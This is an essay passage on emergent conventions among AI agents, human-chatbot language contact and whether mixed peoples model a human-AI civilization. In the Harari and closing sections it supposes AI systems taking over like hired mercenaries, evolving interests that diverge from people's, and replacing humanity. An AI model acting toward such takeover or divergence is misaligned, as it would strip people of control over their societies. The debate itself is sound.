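Before ChatGPT existed, researchers were studying contact between groups of artificial agents, programs that act on their own in a game or task. Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, trained small neural networks in pairs. Each agent saw half of a picture, exchanged messages made of ones and zeros with its partner, and had to choose the right caption out of ten. The messages had no meaning at first. Two agents that played only with each other developed two incompatible codes, but groups of three or more developed a single shared code.

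The researchers then brought separately trained groups into contact by letting some members play with the other group. One group always had ten agents, and the other had between three and ten. When the sizes were clearly unequal, everyone ended up using the larger group's code. When they were equal or nearly equal, a new code formed that resembled both originals about equally. It was also simpler, with fewer ways to express the same thing. Graesser and colleagues called it a creole. Even agents who never met anyone from the other group learned it.

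The resemblance to human creoles is partial, because these agents had no grammar to lose and neither group ruled the other. In Saint-Domingue, a small minority supplied most of the creole's words, but in this simulation a small minority's code disappeared.

Later work supported the finding about group size more than it supported the name. In *Modeling language contact with the Iterated Learning Model*, Bullock and Houghton (2024) simulated a chain of learners, each teaching the next, in which the first learned from a mixture of two languages. When the mixture was 75 to 25 per cent, the majority language almost always re-emerged nearly whole within about ten generations. When the parts were equal, a new language usually formed, but it rarely kept recognisable pieces of either parent, so it was unlike a creole and even less like Michif.

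Other researchers had trouble getting groups of agents to agree. *Language Evolution with Deep Learning* (2024), a review, reports that populations often fail to settle on a shared code, and *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) finds that adding more agents does not reliably produce a better code. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, attribute this to common designs, such as agents that can only speak or only listen. Their agents both spoke and listened, learned only from their own exchanges, and converged on shared words.

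### Conventions among language models

Agents that run on language models already share a language, so researchers have tested whether they can agree on something new. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) put 24 copies of the same model in a group and paired them at random. Each agent picked a letter from a list of ten, and both gained points if they picked the same one. The instructions listed the agent's last five rounds but did not mention a larger group. With three of the four models, the whole group was using a single letter by about the fifteenth round. The oldest model took longer. Groups of up to 200 also reached agreement.

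Some letters won much more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference for them. In a version with only two letters, a preference appeared by an agent's third interaction and then spread through the group. A large enough minority of agents that always used a different letter could overturn a settled convention, and the number needed depended on the model and the letter.

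A choice of letters is a very limited form of culture, and agreement is less certain in other setups. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) placed agents in networks of different shapes. After about 200 rounds, half the runs had three or fewer conventions left, but only a minority had reached a single one.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026, offered a much larger test. It had about 2.6 million registered agents when Li, Li and Zhou studied it in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026). The average content of posts soon became stable, but the posts did not become more alike. Individual agents hardly changed in response to votes or replies, no agent stayed influential for long, and the agents shared no memory of who or what had mattered on the site. Li and colleagues conclude that a large population and frequent contact are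 not enough to produce socialization. The site was still new, so slower change remains possible. Agents in the letter game also earned points for agreeing, while nothing on Moltbook required agreement, and this difference may matter a great deal.

### Groups of people and AI agents

Two studies from 2026 paired people with language models in games about tangrams, ambiguous figures made of geometric shapes. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), one partner described a figure so that the other could find it among ten, and each pair went through the whole set five times. Pairs of people improved from 81 to 93 per cent correct, and their descriptions shrank from about 20 words to 6. Two copies of GPT-5 improved from 56 to 99 per cent, but still used 56 words per description. Pairs of one person and one GPT-5 started at 54 per cent and reached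 only about 70.

People mostly described the figures by what they resembled, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 listed triangles and angles. When the researchers instructed GPT-5 to use short comparisons, more than half of its partners took it for a person, but these pairs still did worse than pairs of people. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need similar ways of interpreting what they see as well as a similar style.

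In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied groups of 24 in which partners changed every round. They varied the share of AI agents and measured how similar everyone's descriptions of one figure were after 40 rounds.

| Share of agents in the group | Similarity of final descriptions, compared with an all-human group |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8% higher |
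| 33.3% | 23% lower |
| 50% | 15% lower |
| 75% | 4% higher |

When there were few agents, the agents tended to adopt the people's descriptions, but when there were many, the people adopted the agents' descriptions. At intermediate numbers, neither group changed its descriptions enough for the two to converge.

The agents all ran on the same model, so they began with very similar descriptions and changed them less than people did. When agents made up a third of the group, Chen and colleagues credited them with 60.7 per cent of its final vocabulary, after adjusting for the size of each side. Equal influence per head would be 50 per cent, so the agents' lead was moderate. When agents made up three-quarters of the group, they decided the content almost entirely. Words such as "rabbit" and "sit" gave way to "triangle" and "asymmetrical", and people agreed less with the final description even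 though they were using it.

Only three agents took part at the lowest share of agents and only six people at the highest, and all the agents came from one family of models. Repeating the one-third condition with a weaker model removed most of the disruption, so the thresholds probably depend on the model.

### Machine culture

In 2023 Levin Brinkmann and his colleagues proposed the term "machine culture" for culture that machines generate or pass on. According to the theory of cultural evolution, culture changes through variation, transmission and selection, and they argued that machines now take part in all three. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) discusses examples of each. A chatbot can produce a phrase nobody has used before, a recommendation program can control who sees it, and people's reactions can determine whether the next chatbot repeats it.

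*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, 2025) describes a test of whether strategies discovered by a machine could last among people. It used a cultural transmission experiment, in which later participants learn from earlier ones. The machine's strategies survived, provided that people were unlikely to find them alone, could learn them and could see that they worked. These conditions also held in Go after 2016, when players began to study and copy the moves of programs that had beaten the best humans.

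The podcast study, on which Brinkmann also worked, shows a second route. "Delve" is no more useful than "explore", and the people in the synonym experiment gained nothing by saying "mug". They seem to have copied the words without noticing. Useful strategies and fashionable words can therefore both pass from machines to people, but people may find strategies easier to reject because they know they are learning them.

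On the human side, the mixing still looks like borrowing. Podcast speakers have taken up perhaps a few dozen words and dropped at least one of them. English borrowed far more from French without becoming a new language. Inheritance describes the AI side better, because a language model had no earlier culture to add human elements to. *Technohybridism* (2026) reports that Farrell and colleagues regard large models as a cultural technology comparable to writing, print or bureaucracy. If they are right, people who pick up a chatbot's words are mostly borrowing from other people.

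A shared culture would need customs that people and AI systems made together and newcomers then learned as their own. Chen's mixed groups made such a custom, but only for one figure, and nobody joined later to learn it. A more lasting mixture may be starting in the training data, because people increasingly write with chatbots and developers train new models partly on the results. Yakura and colleagues argue that human language can therefore no longer serve as an independent source for training, and that the two kinds of culture now form a single system. Their claim seems premature for speech, where they found changes in a small set of words, but more plausible for scientific writing.

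### Growing up with chatbots

Children's use of AI matters more than adults' if, as Patten holds, a culture's continuity depends on who controls upbringing. In December 2025 the Pew Research Center reported that 64 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 17 used chatbots and about three in ten used them daily. In a February 2026 Pew report, 54 per cent of that age group said they had used one for help with schoolwork, 16 per cent for casual conversation and 12 per cent for emotional support or advice.

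Common Sense Media, an American organisation that advises parents, found much more use for companionship. In its 2025 survey, 72 per cent of teenagers had tried an AI companion, which it described as a digital friend or character to talk to, and about half used one regularly. Roughly a third had used one for social purposes such as friendship, emotional support or practising conversation. The surveys worded their questions differently, which probably explains much of the gap. Parents report that younger children use chatbots far less. Pew found in 2025 that 8 per cent of American parents with a child of 12 or under said the child used one.

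On these figures, American children still learn to speak, and acquire most of their early habits, from people. Chatbots play a part in many teenagers' schooling and in fewer teenagers' friendships, and the companies that train them decide much of how they answer. The surveys record what teenagers use chatbots for, but not what they pick up from them. Researchers could study this by recording heavy users and teenagers who rarely use a chatbot and comparing their speech, much as the team in Cabo Verde compared people's speech with their ancestry.

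## Are mixed peoples a good model for a human and AI civilization?

American teenagers who talk to chatbots every day still belong to the peoples they grew up in. But some writers expect people and AI systems to mix into a single civilization, and a few use the history of race, migration and mixture to explain how that might happen.

The comparison can mean that AI systems are becoming something like a people, who will merge with humans. That is hard to believe at present, since even the millions of agents on Moltbook developed no shared memory. It can also mean only that the process is similar, since two sources of culture come into close contact and later generations grow up with both. This is easier to defend, but it still has to fit the facts about how new peoples formed.

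### Chude-Sokei on creolization between people and machines

Louis Chude-Sokei, a professor of English at Boston University, has probably done most to develop the comparison. In "Race and Technology: A Creole History", an essay for HKW, a Berlin arts centre, he argues that creolization happens between humans and technology as well as between peoples. He describes the slave ship, the plantation and the cotton gin as "machines" that enslaved people helped change. African farming traditions altered how plantations worked, and inventors modified their devices in response to enslaved people's resistance. Later, Black musicians made recording technology do new things.

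Applying "creolization" to machines stretches the word a long way. A cotton gin learned nothing from the people who operated it, and Price's complaint that only human beings meet, not cultures, seems to apply even more to machines. Chude-Sokei answers that slavery had already blurred the line between people and machines. American law placed enslaved people somewhere between person, animal and tool, so when they changed the plantation, people classed as less than fully human were shaping a human society. In a conversation published in The Chronic, he says that people now ask of machines what slaveholders asked of slaves: whether they can think, whether they have souls, whether they only mimic us and whether they will revolt.

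Chude-Sokei claims that those who hold power use the same reasoning about machines and enslaved people, not that the two are alike. *Anarchic Artificial Intelligence* (Chude-Sokei, 2021), a short text in the form of a future history, goes further and describes race as an earlier notion of artificial intelligence, because slaveholders dismissed whatever intelligence they saw in their captives as mimicry. He also thinks fears of slave revolt helped create the story of the machine uprising. *Will AI Remember the Days of Slavery?* (Mudede, 2024) starts from a similar connection and opens with a 1983 Detroit techno track in which machines take over and erase everything human.

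Chude-Sokei has also tried to creolize a machine. With the electronic duo Mouse on Mars and a group of programmers, he worked on an AI version of his own voice that trained on the imperfections of human speech instead of its standard forms. It began with babble and grunts and slowly approached standard English. CTM Festival's *Creolisation and Machine Synthesis*, an essay on the project, takes from Brathwaite the idea that each new dialect makes a new music possible and each new music announces a new or transformed people. The team wondered whether inventing a dialect would mean creating a being that spoke it, or whether they had read too much science fiction. The history of Michif suggests that a dialect alone is not enough, because Michif's makers already lived as families and hunted together before they had a language of their own. The AI voice had nobody to talk to in its dialect.

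### Levy's immigrants and Chude-Sokei's reply

David Levy, who funded a prize-winning conversation program in the 1990s, made a simpler comparison, to immigration, in *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007). In a passage reprinted in Cognition and Culture's *Has anyone else enjoyed Love and Sex with Robots?*, he asks readers to imagine robots so nearly human that most people treat them as mental, social and moral beings. He wrote that the effect on society would be as though "hordes of people from a hitherto-unknown and far-off land" had immigrated.

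Levy also expected people to marry robots, and cited interracial marriage as a precedent. In 2008 he told the journalist Choi, in *Humans Marrying Robots?*, that the end of laws against interracial marriage within living memory showed how much marriage could change. The Supreme Court struck down those laws in 1967, when 16 states still had them. In a 2016 lecture, "Why Not Marry a Robot?", Levy returned to his forecast that the first human–robot wedding would take place in Massachusetts around 2050.

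Chude-Sokei discusses both claims in an essay for the journal Glass Bead. He finds Levy's thinking eccentric but useful, and mostly criticizes him for not knowing how much history he is using. He argues that writers have imagined robots through race, sex, immigration and labour for so long that the comparison feels natural, which hides the violence behind it. Levy also describes something that has already happened as if it were a future event. People whom the law had reduced to objects became persons and citizens, and in time married those who had once owned people like them. Chude-Sokei calls this the "first singularity", after the predicted moment when machines equal or surpass human beings.

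Chude-Sokei also thinks Levy chose the wrong legal precedent, and that the one that matters is corporate personhood. The Fourteenth Amendment, adopted in 1868, guaranteed equal protection to "persons" so that former slaves would have it. In the 1880s a railroad company argued that the drafters had meant the word to include companies, and corporations won the amendment's protection even though they were property. In 1896 the Supreme Court upheld segregation under the same amendment, failing the people it was written to protect.

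That history needs some correction, because corporations could own property and sue in court centuries before 1868. The amendment gave them constitutional protection, not personhood itself. But this hardly affects his conclusion that the law can recognise something as a person without anyone deciding that it is human. He expects the acceptance of AI to depend less on how human it seems than on its role in people's lives and on how societies have treated other outsiders.

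Both comparisons are also difficult because enslaved people were always persons, and the laws that called them property were wrong, while it is unclear whether the law could wrong a robot. Levy assumes an answer when he argues from interracial marriage. Chude-Sokei does not, because he is explaining how societies decide who counts. He therefore gives little guidance on how they should decide about machines, beyond asking whether a machine could honour shared values and return what it receives. *Sex robot advocacy*, another criticism of Levy, objects that his comparison degrades migrants by likening them to programmable goods. That is a fair criticism of his phrase about "hordes", and anyone who uses mixed peoples as a model for machines runs the same risk.

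### Writers who expect a merger

Most people who predict that humans and AI will merge do not mention creoles. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted such a merger for decades. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he forecast that AI would reach human level by 2029, that tiny robots in the brain would connect it to computers during the 2030s, and that by 2045 people would have expanded their intelligence about a millionfold. He sees AI as an extension of the human mind, so his merger involves no second people.

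According to MindBlog's summary of his views (2026), the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas compares the joining of people and AI with the origin of the complex cell, when one microbe took in another and the two became a single organism. He regards the joining of people and AI as a major evolutionary transition and "not a rupture". Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) reports that he thinks human societies were an earlier transition of the same kind, and that corporations, religions and markets already think in ways no individual can. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that intelligence is social, and that progress will depend on building mixed societies of people and AI with institutions that can handle cooperation and conflict.

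N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, calls AI systems our nonhuman symbionts. In *Bacteria to AI*, Hayles (2025) proposes a framework that treats humans, other living things and some computers as fellow "cognizers", partly to counter the human arrogance she blames for environmental crises. In a podcast interview, unSILOed's *Episode 649*, she says that people and cognitive technologies design each other, though she is not sure she will like the result. In a post about the book, she describes two older forecasts it covers. The biologist Lynn Margulis and her son Dorion Sagan thought the future of machines looked "less bleak" than that of humans, while the environmentalist James Lovelock imagined machines, free of human commands, enlisting people to help keep the Earth cool.

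Others are more confident. The futurist John M. Smart calls the change "a chrysalis" in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Essays–Chapter 3*. An essay on Noemalab claims that a new being, "Sapiens-AI", already exists, and compares it with a lichen, which is neither the fungus nor the alga that make it up. The essay denies that this being will replace humanity. Its evidence is that people and AI now continuously influence each other's ideas. That is true of some people, but two friends who write songs together also influence each other this way without becoming one organism.

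The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey gives a stricter test in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. He argues that a new individual exists only when the combination itself reproduces, varies and passes on its traits. He describes three routes. In the first, AI systems that do not reproduce coordinate human life and affect which people do well, as institutions do, but normally no new individual forms. In the second, AI systems reproduce and evolve independently, then become tied to humans. In the third, people build an AI component that every child acquires from its parents as part of normal development. Present systems fit the first route, and Rainey describes the subject as speculative.

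### Harari's mercenaries

The historian Yuval Noah Harari also compares AI with immigrants, but he expects a takeover. In *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (World Economic Forum, 2026), a talk at Davos, he told leaders that their countries would soon receive millions of AI immigrants who need no visas. Opponents of immigration say that newcomers take jobs, change the culture and may be disloyal. Harari doubted that this was true of all human immigrants but called it definitely true of AI, which he said would probably be loyal to a company or government in the United States or China.

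Harari also told the legend of Vortigern, a king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his northern enemies. The mercenaries won, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak, and took it. He thinks leaders understand this danger with human mercenaries but overlook it with AI because they still see AI as a tool.

The history is less one-sided than Harari makes it. The Britons kept their language in Wales, and a 2022 study of ancient DNA found that people buried in eastern and southern England in the early Middle Ages had up to about three-quarters of their ancestry from across the North Sea, with most of the rest from local people. The English formed through both conquest and mixture. Harari's warning still holds, since the Britons of eastern England did lose their language, their name and their kingdoms.

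Some scholars reject the idea of a merger for the opposite reason. Farrell and colleagues hold that AI is a cultural technology like writing or print. If so, it is not a party that could take over a society or marry into it, and people can use it without merging with it, as they do with books.

### Can something people made be their second parent?

Few of these writers compare AI with mixed peoples in detail, so several of the objections below are inferences from the history of those peoples. This objection adapts Rainey's biology. The French and the Cree had lived apart for thousands of years before they met, but AI systems learned nearly everything from human writing. Rainey distinguishes partners that join from outside, such as the microbe in the complex cell, from components that a lineage makes for itself. His clearest example of a component is the peroxisome, a small compartment that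 cells build from proteins encoded by their own genes. Cells reliably inherit peroxisomes and depend on them, but peroxisomes don't count as a second ancestor. Today's AI looks more like a component of this kind than a partner from outside.

The best reply is that peoples with a common origin can still mix if they have first grown apart. The Vikings who settled in England spoke a language descended from the same older Germanic speech as English, yet English speakers took a great deal from them, including the word "they". So AI's human origin does not rule it out as a second parent, but it would need to develop ways of its own and pass them on to later AI systems. There are slight signs of this, such as the conventions that groups of language models settle on without instructions. Smart points to OpenAI's February 2026 statement that GPT-5.3-Codex had helped debug its own training.

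But Rainey warns that AI systems that evolve on their own may develop interests that diverge from ours, and that any partnership would then need ways to police conflict. The more AI resembles a second parent, the better the comparison fits and the more conflict there is likely to be.

### A merger without mixed children

Nearly all the peoples in this history began with children who had a parent from each group. Levy's robots could perhaps marry humans, but no child would descend from them, so every person in a human and AI civilization would have only human ancestry. This objection is also an inference, since Levy's critics focus on rights and consent.

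A people can also continue by means other than descent, however. The Yao remained Yao while adopting outsiders, and Patten judges whether a culture continues by who controls upbringing, not by ancestry. Rainey's third route extends this to machines. He imagines a society that requires everyone to have an AI device, which parents hand down to their children. He admits that the example is naive, but it includes the reliable transmission from parent to child that he considers essential. With such transmission, families could differ in their devices, and some combinations could do better than others. Existing chatbots aren't handed down this way, because a company updates a model for all its users at once and children get whatever version is running.

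If a new people did form, its boundary would therefore probably run between groups of humans. Some families might raise their children with AI tutors, work only alongside AI systems and prefer partners who do the same, while others refuse. After a few generations the two groups might no longer marry each other or understand each other's jokes. Something similar happened in Darfur, where Fur households that took up cattle herding came to live as Baggara. AI would then resemble the cattle at least as much as the Baggara, because it would give people a separate way of life without being one of the peoples that mixed.

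### Who would bring up the children?

Harari ended his session at Davos by asking people to consider children whose contact from birth is mostly with AI, which he called "the biggest and scariest psychological experiment in history". By Patten's test, this upbringing would also determine whether older cultures continue. Patten does not discuss AI in his work on continuity, so this application is also an inference.

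Control could pass to companies before it passed to AI systems. Humans would still be in control, but a few firms would hold what millions of families and teachers now share. A Danish child who learns to read, argue and apologise partly from an American chatbot grows up partly under American influence, even if the chatbot speaks Danish. The closest precedent is probably the Mexican rural school, where officials in the capital decided what village children should become.

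The most hopeful reply is that AI mostly teaches what it learned from people. Suppose that AI systems supply half of every generation's upbringing, and that a share *h* of what they teach comes from older human culture. Then a fraction 0.5 × (1 − *h*) of each generation's upbringing is foreign to that culture, and the share still tracing back to it after *n* generations is

(1 − 0.5 × (1 − *h*))^*n*

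After five generations, 77 per cent remains if *h* is nine-tenths, but only 24 per cent if it is a half. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure *h*, but they show that a large role for AI need not erase a culture quickly as long as what the AI teaches stays close to human sources. If enough recordings exist, a community could also choose to use AI to teach children a language such as Michif, which few living people can still teach.

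This reply covers what children learn but not who decides it, which is what Patten's test concerns. By that test, a people that let a company choose its children's lessons would be losing its culture even if the lessons were good. The reply works fully only if parents and communities can inspect and change what an AI system teaches, and can do without the system.

### Who is under compulsion?

The creole societies of the Caribbean formed under slavery. One might therefore object that using them as a hopeful model for AI treats a crime as a useful example, or that the model fails because, in the case of AI, nobody has captured anyone.

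Whether AI systems can be coerced depends on whether they have interests. If they do, companies that own, copy and sell them are doing some of the things slaveholders did. Levy told Choi that a robot spouse should sometimes refuse requests, and that its owner could program how much it disagrees. But a robot cannot really refuse if its owner controls how much it disagrees. Chude-Sokei adds that manufacturers have little reason to want machines recognised as persons, because they could then no longer sell them freely or put them to work without granting them rights.

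If AI systems have no interests, only humans are under compulsion. A worker may have to use AI to keep a job, and a pupil may have no other tutor. These pressures are real but far milder than those of the plantation. A closer comparison would be Misael, the Machiguenga archer who moved to a river port for its school.

Supporters of the comparison can also choose other precedents, such as the Métis, who formed mainly through trade and marriage. Traders often held more power than their wives' families, but neither side owned the other. In the Caribbean, however, enslaved people strongly influenced their owners' speech and habits, and this did not make them free. Evidence that people and AI influence each other, which Hayles and the Noemalab essay emphasize, therefore does not show that they do so on fair terms.

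### No parent people elsewhere

Almost every parent people in these cases lived on apart from the new one, as the French and the Cree did. A merger between AI and all of humanity would leave no such people. This inference from the historical cases is the most serious objection, because if the merger turned out badly, people would have only records of what life had been like before. Nahuatl, by contrast, still has native speakers to learn from.

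Agüera y Arcas (2025) writes that each evolutionary transition creates something richer "even as its earlier forms persist". That is true of the complex cell, since bacteria are still everywhere, but they persist because most never joined one. The microbes that did join became mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's energy. A human mitochondrion has kept 37 genes, while its free-living relatives have more than a thousand, and it cannot live alone. The merger may not have been a rupture for life as a whole, but it was close to one for the partner that went inside, and his comparison leaves open whether that partner would be humans or AI.

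The reply with the most historical support is that some people would have to stay apart, and some probably would. The Old Order Amish, who number around 400,000 in North America, decide as communities which technologies to accept, and their population is growing fast. Judging by Mexico's Indigenous peoples, such groups would need their own land, villages and recognised officials. A right to refuse AI would do little to help families scattered through cities where every school and employer used it.

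No Gallo-Romans remained outside France, yet the French carry on the Gallo-Roman language. This is a good argument that a complete merger with AI could continue humanity even if no separate human population survived, though the merger would be no easier to reverse.

### Continuation, replacement or both

A merged civilization could take any of three forms. The table gives an example of each, in terms of what a parent people can pass on.

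| | Continues humanity | Replaces humanity | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | People go on having children | Few or no human births | People go on having children |
| Language and upbringing | People raise their children, with AI help they can change or refuse | AI systems mostly teach other AI systems | AI systems do much of the teaching, largely from human sources |
| Political standing | Human communities keep their own governments | No human body can make a binding decision | Only joint institutions of people and AI can make laws |

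In the first case, AI would have added much to human culture without taking control of it, and the culture would have changed without being lost, as Quebec's did. Existing peoples might have changed without a new one forming.

The second case need not involve violence. People might have fewer children each generation and leave more decisions to AI, until no humans remained. Some writers would not call this replacement. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, described intelligent machines in *Mind Children* (1988) as humanity's offspring, who would inherit the future. Patten's test gives him some support, because humans controlled the machines' training, so a civilization of machines would partly continue human culture even with no humans alive. This shows that when people ask whether humanity would survive, they care about whether anyone would still be there to live by its culture, as well as whether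 the culture would continue.

In the third case, humanity would be absorbed into a joint civilization, as the Gallo-Romans were. Its languages, stories and much of its law would carry over, but no separate human body could make a treaty with the AI systems or withdraw from one. Whether that outcome was acceptable would depend largely on how people had entered it, and on whether AI systems could hold property, sue and run companies as legal persons. *When AI Becomes The New Immigrant* (Marr, 2026) reports that Harari pressed the question of legal personhood because AI systems can make decisions, unlike the rivers and gods that some countries already treat as legal persons.

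Continuation and replacement could also happen together. In the near future, it seems most likely that humanity as a whole will continue while some smaller peoples come to an end, because AI systems work best in widely spoken languages and a few companies in two countries train most of the leading models. Misael's children in Boca Manu already had Spanish-speaking teachers, and an AI tutor that speaks Spanish well and Machiguenga badly would push them further toward Spanish.
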